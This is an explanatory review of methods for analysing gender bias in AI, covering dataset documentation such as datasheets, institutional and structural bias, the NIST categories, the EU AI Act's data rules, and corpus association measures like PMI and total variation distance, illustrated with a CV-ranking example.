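# Methods for analysing gender bias in AI: datasets, institutions and social structures

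## What bias means at the level of data, institutions and society

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is the unfair treatment or depiction of people based on their gender, by an AI system or through its use. It can appear in software that translates text, recognises faces, approves loans or sorts job applications. Some researchers look for its cause in the data developers use to build a system, others in the organisations that make and use the system, and others in the society in which those organisations operate.

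All of these causes can affect a tool that ranks job applicants. Suppose an engineering firm receives 400 job applications, 300 from men and 100 from women. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and write text, scores each CV. Recruiters read only the 40 highest-scoring CVs. One applicant graduated eleven years ago. She has worked as an engineer for nine years since then and spent the other two looking after a small child and then her father. Her CV ranks 63rd, so the recruiters don't read it.

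Part of the reason may be the text the model learned from. If engineers in that text are mostly men, then a woman's first name, or the captaincy of a women's football team, may make a CV fit the model's pattern of an engineer slightly less well. This is dataset-level bias, a skew that an investigator can find by examining the data alone, including who appears in it and what they are associated with. For example, someone could count the men and women among the engineers in the text without knowing anything about the firm.

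The firm's own rules may also have lowered her ranking. It has set the tool to deduct points for any employment gap longer than a year. A manager introduced the deduction to weed out unreliable candidates and did not think about women. Institutional bias is unequal treatment or unequal outcomes produced by a particular organisation's rules, incentives and routines, and it does not require ill will.

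Women do more of the unpaid care of children and elderly relatives than men do, so more of them have career breaks, years of part-time work and late promotions. This pattern results from the combined effects of employers, schools, tax rules, childcare prices and family habits, rather than from the decisions of any one firm. It is an example of structural injustice, which is lasting disadvantage that many institutions and practices produce together, often with no single wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in detail.

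Institutional bias and structural injustice differ in who would have to change to end them. The firm can end this piece of institutional bias immediately by dropping its deduction. No single firm can end the structural injustice, because the applicant would still have nine years of experience where a man who graduated with her has eleven, and every employer that rewards experience would put him ahead of her.

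In practice the two interact. The deduction for career breaks hurts women as a group only because women take most of them; if men took half, the same rule would penalise carers without favouring either sex. For the same reason, deleting names and genders from the CVs does little good. The career break is a proxy, a variable that carries information about gender even when gender is not recorded.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021), a paper on AI in schools, describes sexism and racism as interlocking systems sustained by ordinary routines, and argues that the usual test of fairness misses them. That test typically asks whether a model performs equally well for each group. A hiring model could pass it and still do damage. It might predict who will stay in the job for five years with equal accuracy for men and women, yet reject more women because more of them leave when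 a parent falls ill. Madaio and colleagues find a precedent in school examinations, where test designers have checked questions for differences between groups for some sixty years but given little attention to how "ability" was defined. Equal error rates do not show that an outcome is just, though they are a practical standard, because a firm can compute an error rate and a regulator can hold the firm to it, whereas a diagnosis of society as a whole leaves it unclear what the firm should do next.

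### How a model takes in a skew

Training data is the collection of examples that a training procedure uses to set a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in passages from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does, the model learns to give "he" a higher probability because this improves its predictions, even though nobody has taught it that engineers are men.

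Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and preferences. It uses much smaller collections, typically of model answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers can use this stage to discourage stereotyped answers, so a skew in the pretraining text may not appear in what the finished model writes. The judgements can also introduce their own skew. If the engineering firm trains the tool further on its past hiring decisions, its recruiters' old habits become a pattern in a dataset, and the institutional bias becomes dataset-level bias as well.

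### Two kinds of harm

The levels describe where a disadvantage comes from. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts research on language technology by what the harm does to people. An allocative harm ("allocational" in the paper) withholds a job, benefit, loan or other resource. A representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, for example by stereotype or omission. When the engineer misses the top 40, the harm is allocative. If the tool also writes a summary of each candidate and calls her "supportive" where it calls a man with the same record "decisive", that is a representational harm, even if she gets the job.

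Blodgett and colleagues argue that a demeaning depiction is harmful in itself, not just a warning sign of allocational harm, because language is one of the ways people pass on beliefs about social groups. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, repeat a more detailed list of representational harms from earlier work by Dev and colleagues: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure, and worse quality of service for some groups. Worse quality of service blurs the line between representational and allocational harm. Software that mishears women's voices in an automated interview may not depict anyone, but it could easily keep someone from getting a job.

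### Two earlier ways of dividing bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the idea that bias in a computer system has several origins in 1996, and Ghosh and Wilson credit them with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems. They define a system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions must hold. A tool that adds five points to every CV makes a systematic error but treats nobody unfairly. A recruiter who misreads one CV may treat that applicant unfairly, but the error is not systematic.

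Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into preexisting, technical and emergent. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and exists before anyone builds the system. Examples are the unequal division of care work and a firm's old hiring habits. Technical bias comes from technical limits or design choices, as when a program can store a career only as a number of unbroken years. Emergent bias appears once the system is in use. For example, a tool built to rank new graduates, who seldom have career breaks, could become biased when a firm uses it to rank applicants in their forties.

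This division mostly follows time: before the system, during its design, after its release. The American standards institute NIST drew the lines differently. In its Special Publication 1270, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, name three categories:

- Systemic bias results from procedures and practices of institutions that favour some social groups and disadvantage others, often because most people are simply following existing rules.
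- Statistical and computational bias stems from errors that arise when a sample does not represent the population, and can occur without any prejudice.
- Human bias consists of systematic errors in thinking, such as a recruiter's habit of trusting whatever the screen shows.

Their main complaint is that efforts to address AI bias focus on the statistical category and overlook the other two. But the scheme also has a weakness, because its "systemic" category combines historical, societal and institutional bias. The firm's deduction and the division of care work would both fall under it, although a manager can abolish only the deduction. The statistical category is also narrower than dataset-level bias. Text that accurately records that most engineers are men is a representative sample, so it has no statistical bias in this sense, but a model can still learn from it to associate engineering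 with men.

Schwartz and colleagues (2022) also summarise how American courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which a decision treats someone less favourably because of a trait such as sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group. The firm's deduction for career gaps may be an example of disparate impact. The federal guidelines that the paper quotes generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. If 33 of the 300 men and 7 of the 100 women reach the firm's top 40, the rates are 11% and 7%. The ratio is about 0.64, well below the threshold. This ratio measures the size of the disadvantage, but it would be the same whether the cause was the training text, the deduction or the applicants' unequal careers.

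As of May 2026, NIST listed no successor to the publication and still described it as a first step on its *AI Research* page on harmful bias. A related guide, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as well as to misinformation and climate change.

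### What happens when nobody defines the word

Most researchers do not say which of these many meanings of bias they have in mind. Ghosh and Wilson searched ten years of work from four leading venues for AI research and read 189 papers on bias in AI systems. They found no working definition of bias in 155 of them (82%). Of these, 61 gave only examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man, and the other 94 gave only a mathematical score.

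The 82% needs careful reading because a formula is a kind of definition. The papers with neither a formula nor a definition in words number 61, about a third of the total. A formula lets other people repeat the calculation and compare models, but on its own it doesn't explain why a high score is bad, or for whom.

One of the scores that Ghosh and Wilson quote shows the difficulty. Ghate, Choudhry and Bannihatti Kumar (2024) measure gender bias in a set of retrieved images as the normalised absolute difference between the counts for each gender. With *w* images of women and *m* of men, and taking the total as the normaliser, that is

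|*w* − *m*| / (*w* + *m*).

A search for "nurse" that returns 80 women and 20 men scores 0.6, and so does one that returns 20 women and 80 men, though hardly anyone would say the two results show the same stereotype. A perfect score of zero requires equal numbers, so anyone who uses the formula assumes that half the nurses pictured should be men. If nine in ten of a country's nurses are women, someone who wants the pictures to match the workforce will conclude that the first search shows too few women, while someone who wants them to weaken the stereotype will conclude that it shows too many. The gender split used to judge a result is called the reference distribution, and there is no mathematical way to choose it.

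Ghosh and Wilson also object to the assumption that every skew is a fault. They give the hypothetical example of a model that prioritises older adults and young children for flu vaccines. Favouring these groups is appropriate because they are at greater risk. Ghosh and Wilson therefore distinguish "bias", a leaning, from "harm", and ask researchers to show that a leaning produces inequitable results before they try to remove it.

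Of the 189 papers, 151 (79.9%) studied gender bias, and 37 concentrated on links between gender and occupation. Researchers most often said they chose gender for convenience, because large datasets with gender labels already exist. These labels are usually binary, so the evidence is rather narrow. Of the 151 papers, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

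Blodgett and colleagues had reported similar vagueness five years earlier, in a review of 146 papers on bias in systems that process written language. The two reviews' figures are not directly comparable, because Blodgett and colleagues classified the papers' motives and techniques, while Ghosh and Wilson looked for definitions. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers gave only a vague motive or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical concern behind them and were often motivated by system performance instead. They also showed that researchers had used "racial bias" for several different things: word representations that place African American names near unpleasant words, programs that score the emotion of a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filters penalise people for how they write,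 while the first two findings concern names in a text, and the three cannot be measured on a common scale. The advice to define terms has had little visible effect. Ghosh and Wilson found three later papers that gave a definition and cited the earlier review as the reason.

The mismatch most relevant to hiring is between the harms that concerned researchers and those they measured. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocative harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce one. Papers that linked stereotypes to lost opportunities usually suggested an effect on CV filtering, but many did not measure it. Finding that a model associates "engineer" more closely with "he" than with "she" does not establish that the applicant in 63rd place would have ranked higher under a man's name. Establishing that requires testing the ranking itself, as audits of applicant screening do.

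## Documentation checklists for datasets

A documentation checklist is a fixed list of questions about a dataset that its creators answer in writing. They say where the data came from, what it contains, and what others should and should not use it for. A checklist can reveal bias only by making people examine the data and record what they find, because it doesn't measure anything itself. For example, creators who are asked how many of the engineers in a dataset are women must either count them or state that nobody has.

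The written record matters because the people who train a model often did not collect its data. They may get that data from another department, which gathered it for sales or quality control, or download it from a public site.

### The questions in a datasheet

The best-known form is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions follow the life of a dataset in seven parts: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. It advises dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan, and to answer each part as they reach that stage.

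One question in the composition part is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender. If it does, creators describe how they identified the groups and give each group's share of the dataset. The method matters as much as the shares. In a collection of photographs, the gender labels may come from the people pictured, or they may record perceived gender, which a viewer or program assigns from appearance and which may differ from a person's own identity.

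Other questions can reveal a skew less directly. Creators who used a sample explain whether it represents the larger set and how they checked. They give the period the data comes from, which matters for text written when few women were engineers. They list what they removed during cleaning and say whether they kept the raw data, which others need to check the effect of the removal. Under uses, they describe anything in the data or its collection that could lead to unfair treatment, such as stereotyping, and name tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. The answers on distribution and maintenance seldom reveal a skew, but a user who finds one can learn from them whom to contact and whether the creators will correct it.

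Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. They also reworded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

Finding a skew in a dataset often requires demographic labels that its creators do not have, sometimes for privacy reasons. People who scrape text from websites, for instance, usually cannot ask the writers who they are. Aggregate figures occasionally help. The Enron emails, a collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company, lack demographic details for each employee, but these details exist for the workforce as a whole.

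### A datasheet for job advertisements

Consider an invented collection. A software company has gathered 50,000 job advertisements to train a program that drafts new ones. One of its customers is the engineering firm with the CV-ranking tool. An employee fills in the datasheet honestly, in an afternoon. These are the answers that bear on gender:

| Question (shortened) | Answer | What a reader can learn | What stays hidden |
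|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To train a program that drafts job advertisements. | Gendered wording in the collection may turn up in new advertisements. | Whether the collection has any gendered wording. |
| Is it a sample, and does it represent the larger set? | It covers two job boards from 2016 to 2020. Technical and engineering posts make up 62%. | Nursing and care jobs are scarce, so the program will learn mostly from the wording of male-dominated trades. | Who read the advertisements and who applied. |
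| Does each item have a label? | Yes. "Successful" means that the employer filled the post within 30 days. | An advertisement that put women off still counts as successful if a man took the job in time. | The gender of applicants and recruits. |
| Does the dataset relate to people? If so, does it identify groups such as women and men? | No, the advertisements describe jobs. | Nobody looked for gender. | Every "he", "salesman" and "maternity cover" in the text. |
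| Did you clean the data? | We removed 8,000 advertisements of under 100 words, most of them for part-time posts. | The cleaning cut part-time work, which more women than men do. | Whether the program will leave part-time hours out of its drafts. |
| Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Setting salaries, because half the advertisements state no pay. | The employee thought about misuse. | Any misuse that the employee did not think of. |

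"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) places its question about gender after one on whether the dataset relates to people, and anyone who answers no to the earlier question may skip the rest of that section. A mistaken no does more damage than any other wrong answer, because the question about gender is then never reached. The mistake is easy to make with job advertisements, which contain no people but often describe the kind of person the employer has in mind.

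Suppose a more careful colleague answers yes and searches the text for pronouns that refer to the future employee. She finds "he" in 1,900 advertisements and "she" in 300. The datasheet led her to look, but she got these figures by counting. She still has to decide what split to compare them with. About 86% of the pronouns are male, which is a large skew compared with an even split, but roughly what one would expect if men hold 85% of the jobs in the collection.

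The answer about cleaning is valuable because nobody could discover the 8,000 missing advertisements by examining the finished collection. Only the people who deleted them can report the decision. It is a clue to institutional bias, in this case a routine rule about length that happened to remove part-time work. No answer on the form would explain why more women than men work part-time, which is a question about social structure.

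### Data statements, data cards and fairness checklists

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement concentrates on the people behind the text, describing the speakers or writers, the variety of language they use, and the annotators who labelled the data. Gebru and colleagues' general list gives these matters less space, and they cite Bender and Friedman's suggestion that an annotator's native language or socioeconomic status may be worth recording. A data statement for the job advertisements would need to describe who wrote them, and the software company might find that it doesn't know.

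A data card is shorter than a datasheet. Google researchers released one with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Gebru and colleagues call it a lightweight datasheet. More people will probably read a short card, but its writer may well leave out a detail like the 8,000 deleted advertisements.

Fairness checklists cover a whole project as well as its data. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Its items run from the first idea for a system to after its launch, so a team has to consider whom the system might harm before any dataset exists. They found that a checklist could turn improvised checks into a regular procedure and strengthen the position of individual employees who raise concerns. They also warned that people may misuse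 a checklist that does not fit their needs. Other researchers propose extending dataset documentation to cover the labour and power relations behind a dataset, or adding a data bias profile that reports measured skews.

### Whether a datasheet helps its reader

In an experiment for *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a task with several ethical problems built in. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on camera, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received the same 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected to be unbalanced. About 71% appeared to show men and 24% women, and 89% appeared to show white people.

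Boyd randomly assigned 11 engineers to also receive a datasheet and 12 to work without one. The engineers worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers while thinking aloud. She then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the datasheet made no difference, random assignment would still put its group at least this far ahead about 15% of the time. The groups were almost level on biased training data, the problem closest to gender bias, with five engineers raising it against four.

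The test also favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote it herself and stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so the engineers only had to read about the skew. The creators of a real dataset may not have noticed it. But the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and Boyd thinks participants may have been thinking about race and policing more than usual. That could have made the group without a datasheet unusually alert.

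Some individual sessions are more informative than the totals. One engineer without a datasheet mentioned *Coded Bias*, a project about bias in face recognition, almost at once, but then judged the photographs "almost uniformly distributed", although they showed about three men for every woman. Knowing about bias in general did not help this engineer notice it in the photographs, but a written figure for the ratio might have. Another engineer had a datasheet and dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the job. But after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people pictured, this engineer reported "starting to feel uncomfortable" and began to think beyond the technical task.

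Engineers who noticed the imbalance disagreed on the remedy. When they discussed what mix of people the data should contain, four wanted it to match the shops' locations or customers, and four wanted equal numbers from each group. Two mentioned the population of the United States, two wanted whatever mix would make the software similarly accurate for everyone, and one suggested the population of criminals. Some gave more than one answer. Reporting the actual split in a datasheet does not determine which of these reference distributions is right.

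### How well people fill in the forms

Boyd's engineers had a complete datasheet to read. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied practitioners who had to write one. They recruited 15 people at a large international technology company, one of whom dropped out. The other 14 received a 15-page document containing the 51 datasheet questions and were asked to answer them for a dataset they had recently worked with. Heger and colleagues interviewed each participant before and after the task.

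Only one of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed was detailed throughout. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to elaborate. When they did not know an answer, they often left it blank, and only one asked a colleague for help. Five said there was no task for which people should avoid their dataset. One participant found the question about stereotyping and other unfair treatment too broad, and another objected that they "cannot predict the future".

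Participants generally did not connect the questions with fairness or harm until an interviewer prompted them. They mainly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should. One said of the incentives, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

The exercise may have produced worse answers than a well-run process would. Participants received all the questions at once, for data that already existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and starting to answer them before collecting the data. Ten of the 14 also chose streaming datasets, which grow continuously and do not fit the questions well. For these reasons, Heger and colleagues say their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. It is still good evidence of what a busy employee writes when nobody requires the document or sets aside time for it.

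Researchers who publish a dataset for others to use have more reason to document it, but their documentation is also patchy. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 datasets that appeared between 2021 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six had no datasheet or similar document, and the other 19 had one with shortcomings. Some creators had altered the standard form and lost essential details, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

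Judging the quality of an answer was harder than checking whether one was given. Bhardwaj and colleagues had three people rate each dataset's documentation for qualities such as representativeness and ethics. For one dataset, one rater gave the discussion of possible negative effects full marks, another gave it partial marks and the third gave it none.

In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) scored the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, using generous criteria. For example, a dataset received credit for consent if its documentation satisfied any one of nine indicators. Even so, only one ethical category, which covered ownership, licensing and attribution, earned credit for more than half the datasets, and naming a licence was enough to earn it.

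How often the documentation included information about representation, the category most relevant to gender balance, depended on how the creators had obtained the data. It did so for more than half of the datasets whose creators had recorded people directly, and for just under half of those crowdsourced from a large group of mostly anonymous contributors. For scraped datasets, the documentation included almost no information on ethical matters other than ownership. Scraping was also the main source of datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, so the largest datasets tend to come with the least information about the people in them.

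Siddik and Pandit (2024), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, similarly searched Kaggle and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing datasets, for a dataset documented fully enough to test a new form for medical data. They found none that suited them and invented their examples instead. They do not say how many datasets they looked at, so their experience supports the other studies but does not provide a figure.

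### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications. Once these rules apply, a system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

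Much of Article 10 covers the same topics as a datasheet, including the origin of the data, its labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it and any gaps. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. An annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets. But Article 10 does not prescribe a measure of bias, a threshold or a reference distribution. The maker of the engineering firm's ranking tool would have to check its data for gender bias but could largely decide how. The company with the 50,000 job advertisements might have no such duty, because a program that only drafts advertisements probably falls outside the high-risk category.

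The duty was to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay first among the eight changes it advises companies to prioritise.

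The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. To detect bias, a provider may need personal data that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, normally forbids it to process. These "special categories" include ethnic origin, health and political opinions but not gender, so a provider can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. It needs special permission to compare women of different ethnic origins, or women with and without a disability.

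The 2024 Act gave that permission to providers of high-risk systems where the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment puts it in a new Article 4a and, as Orrick reports, extends it. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a provider of a high-risk system must still meet all of several conditions, including that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 4a is one of only two exceptions to the rule that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

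The word "strictly" was contested during negotiations on the amendment. In January 2026 two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. The political agreement in May restored the standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms that it applies under the amended Act, in force since 27 July 2026.

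### Whether checklists become a formality

A legal duty may give people time to fill in a form, but it can also encourage them to write only the minimum. One of Heger and colleagues' participants already thought that a minimal answer would "still be okay". Siddik and Pandit warn that when a document reports on only some kinds of bias, such as gender bias, readers may assume that somebody has found and dealt with the rest.

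Gebru and colleagues reply that they intended the questions to make creators reflect on their choices while they can still change them, not to serve as a checklist. They oppose automating the answers for the same reason. A program could have counted the 50,000 job advertisements and reported that half state no pay, but it would not have led anyone at the company to reconsider the rule that removed the short ones.

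Many of the practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted automation wherever possible, to save effort and because an answer from two years ago may no longer be true. Heger and colleagues accept that this wish conflicts with the aim of prompting reflection. The conflict is smaller if a form separates the questions a program can answer from those that need human judgement. A program can update sizes, dates and pronoun counts more reliably than a person can, but a person still has to judge which uses are unsuitable and why. Siddik and Pandit's machine-readable form mixes the two kinds of question. Its 55 fields include one for the gender of the people in the data and others for how likely particular kinds of bias are.

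Little direct evidence supports the case for documentation as a prompt for reflection. Some of Heger and colleagues' participants found the exercise thought-provoking, and one said it made them think about other datasets too. Boyd studied people who read a datasheet rather than people who wrote one. Neither study measured whether anyone went on to build a better dataset.

Boyd's interviews also suggest that managers could ask engineers directly whether they see any ethical or legal issues, without using a 15-page form. By the time Boyd had asked this question, every engineer without a datasheet had named at least one issue. The only participant who named none had received a datasheet but not opened it. Boyd suspects that engineers who hear the question at every meeting will eventually say no out of habit, so she suggests asking at irregular intervals. She also recommends making ethical scrutiny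 part of engineers' job descriptions and performance reviews, to give them a reason to answer carefully.

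## Counting gendered associations in text

A word, role or topic has a gendered association when it appears with one gender more often than would be expected from a stated reference. The colleague who counted 1,900 uses of "he" and 300 of "she" in the job advertisements used the simplest method that can reveal such an association. Researchers count words in the same way in text collections (corpora) of up to trillions of words to find which links between gender and work, character or place a language model could learn from its training data.

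Counting gendered associations takes only simple arithmetic, but researchers must first make harder decisions about which words stand for women and men, how close together two words must be to count as associated, and what split to treat as unbiased.

### From word lists to counts

An investigator starts with two lists of gendered words. A typical female list contains "she", "her", "woman" and "mother", and the male list contains their counterparts. The investigator then chooses target words, such as occupations, adjectives or places, and sets a window. A gendered word and a target word count as occurring together if both fall within this window, which can be a fixed number of words, a sentence or a whole document.

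The choice of window affects the result. In "The engineer inspected the bridge. She found a crack", a sentence window misses the link between "engineer" and "she". A document window counts it, but also links "engineer" with the male word "husband" if the engineer's husband is mentioned three pages later.

Suppose a corpus has 6,000 sentences with male words and 4,000 with female words, not counting sentences that have both. "Engineer" appears in 160 of the male sentences and 40 of the female ones, so 20% of these appearances are in female sentences.

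The raw ratio of four to one exaggerates the link with men because the corpus has more male sentences than female ones. To correct for this, the investigator normalises each count by dividing it by the number of sentences for that gender. "Engineer" occurs in 2.67% of the male sentences and 1% of the female ones, a ratio of about 2.7 to one.

A dataset can contain more female words than male ones and still associate most occupations with men. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses from the post-training of OLMo 3, an open language model. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, at 2,412,130 to 2,239,724. Yet most occupations in the data appeared mainly with men, and among the 15 occupations they studied closely, those that leaned female were mostly caring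 and secretarial jobs.

### Two measures of association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For a gender *g* and a word *w*,

PMI(*g*, *w*) = log₂ [ *p*(*g*, *w*) / (*p*(*g*) × *p*(*w*)) ].

Here *p*(*g*, *w*) is the share of all gendered sentences that belong to gender *g* and contain word *w*, *p*(*g*) is the share that belong to *g*, and *p*(*w*) is the share that contain *w*. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits. A PMI of zero means no association, 1 bit means that the pair occurs twice as often as independence predicts, and −1 bit means half as often.

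"Engineer" occurs in 200 of the 10,000 sentences. If the word had nothing to do with gender, about 120 of these would be male and 80 female, the same proportions as in the whole corpus. In fact, 160 are male and 40 are female. The PMI of "engineer" is therefore log₂(160/120) ≈ 0.42 bits with male and log₂(40/80) = −1 bit with female.

PMI can mislead comparisons between genders because its maximum, log₂(1/*p*(*g*)), is larger for the rarer gender. In this corpus, a word that occurs only in male sentences has a PMI of 0.74 bits with male, while one that occurs only in female sentences has a PMI of 1.32 bits with female. Someone who ranked words by PMI might conclude that the text stereotypes women more strongly than men, when it only mentions women less often.

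The log ratio of word probabilities avoids this problem. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, derive it by subtracting one PMI from the other, which cancels out the word's overall frequency:

PMI(male, *w*) − PMI(female, *w*) = log₂ [ *p*(*w* | male) / *p*(*w* | female) ].

The term *p*(*w* | male) is the probability that a male sentence contains the word. For "engineer", the result is 0.42 − (−1) = 1.42 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 2.67, the ratio of the normalised counts. A log ratio is also easy to put into words. For example, Valentini and colleagues found that "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones in English Wikipedia articles from 2014, using a window of ten words.

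Both measures compare the gender split for each job with the split in the whole corpus. If men outnumbered women nine to one in all gendered sentences and in those about each job, every PMI and log ratio would be zero despite the imbalance.

### The choice of reference

The stereotypical association score lets the investigator choose an outside standard. For each target word, the investigator calculates the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares *p* and the reference shares *r*:

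TVD = ½ ( |*p*(male) − *r*(male)| + |*p*(female) − *r*(female)| ).

With only two genders the two differences are equal, so the distance is simply the gap between the observed and expected female shares. The score for a group of words is the average of their distances. "Engineer", with its female share of 20%, gives these results:

| Reference distribution | Expected female share | Distance | Conclusion about the text |
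|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0.30 | It shows far too few female engineers. |
| Average for the corpus | 40% | 0.20 | Women appear less often as engineers than they do in general. |
| An engineering workforce that is 17% female | 17% | 0.03 | It shows slightly more female engineers than the workforce contains. |

The count is the same in every row. The distance also has no sign, so readers cannot tell from the 0.03 alone that the text is skewed toward women.

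Choosing a reference is a value judgement, as it was with the pictures of nurses. Using the workforce figure treats the present division of labour as the norm, so if structural injustice keeps women out of engineering, a text that reproduces their absence will score as unbiased. Using the corpus average shows how engineering differs from the rest of the corpus, but it accepts any general shortage of women in the text. Gadhia and colleagues compare their results with American labour statistics but say they do not consider these a target for models.

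One proposal is that a program's task should determine whether it reflects actual gender differences or stays neutral. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a study of gender and urban places, distinguishes descriptive tasks from normative ones. A program that describes the typical customers of a beauty salon should reflect who goes there, whereas one that advises a city on which facilities to build should stay neutral between women and men. This distinction helps in clear cases, but a program that drafts job advertisements both describes a job and influences who applies, so someone still has to decide which purpose matters more.

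Even researchers who settle on labour statistics have several figures to choose from. According to *Numbers Matter*, a report from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, women held 4.3% of construction trade jobs in the United States in 2025 and 3.1% of carpenters' jobs, but just over 11% of all jobs in the construction industry, including office work. The annual averages for 2024 and 2025 are not fully comparable because a government shutdown prevented data collection in October 2025. Labour statistics also count workers, whereas a corpus contains mentions of workers, many of them in other countries or earlier decades.

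### Jobs in the Dolma corpus

The most extensive of these counts used Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 220 occupations and retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each. They then searched the documents for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word.

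Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared in the corpus more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's shares were generally lower than in American labour statistics, so the fact that men hold most of the jobs in some fields only partly explains the skew. Models trained on Dolma show a similar skew before post-training.

Thaler and colleagues also calculated association scores by sector, with equal numbers as the reference. Construction and extraction scored 0.37, computing and mathematics 0.32, and architecture and engineering 0.31. Cleaning scored 0.02 and healthcare support 0.01. Women are so scarce in the corpus as a whole that even the jobs most associated with them come out close to an even split, so these low scores do not mean that the text is free of stereotypes about cleaners and care workers.

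Grouping occupations can also hide a skew. The cleaning sector, which consists of "homemaker", "cleaner", "housekeeper" and "janitor", scores only 0.02, although "homemaker" alone lies 0.35 from an even split. An average of the four distances would be higher, so the sector score presumably comes from combined shares, in which a male lean in a job such as "janitor" offsets the female lean in "homemaker".

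The construction score shows how much the choice of reference matters. A distance of 0.37 from equal numbers, or a female share of about 13%, makes construction the most stereotyped sector in the corpus by this measure. But 13% is about three times women's actual share of American construction trade jobs, so Dolma overrepresents women in construction relative to that share.

### Places in the C4 corpus

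Su and colleagues applied the method to places instead of jobs. They chose 62 kinds of urban place, 43 public and 19 private, and retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each from C4, a large corpus of web pages. For each place, they counted the sentences that mentioned it together with female words and divided that count by the total number of female words associated with the place. They did the same for male words, then expressed each rate as a share of their sum.

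A result of 50% means that the place is equally associated with both genders, after allowing for how often each gender appears. Counting sentences instead of words in the invented corpus would give "engineer" a female share of 1 / (1 + 2.67), or about 27%, compared with 20% before normalisation.

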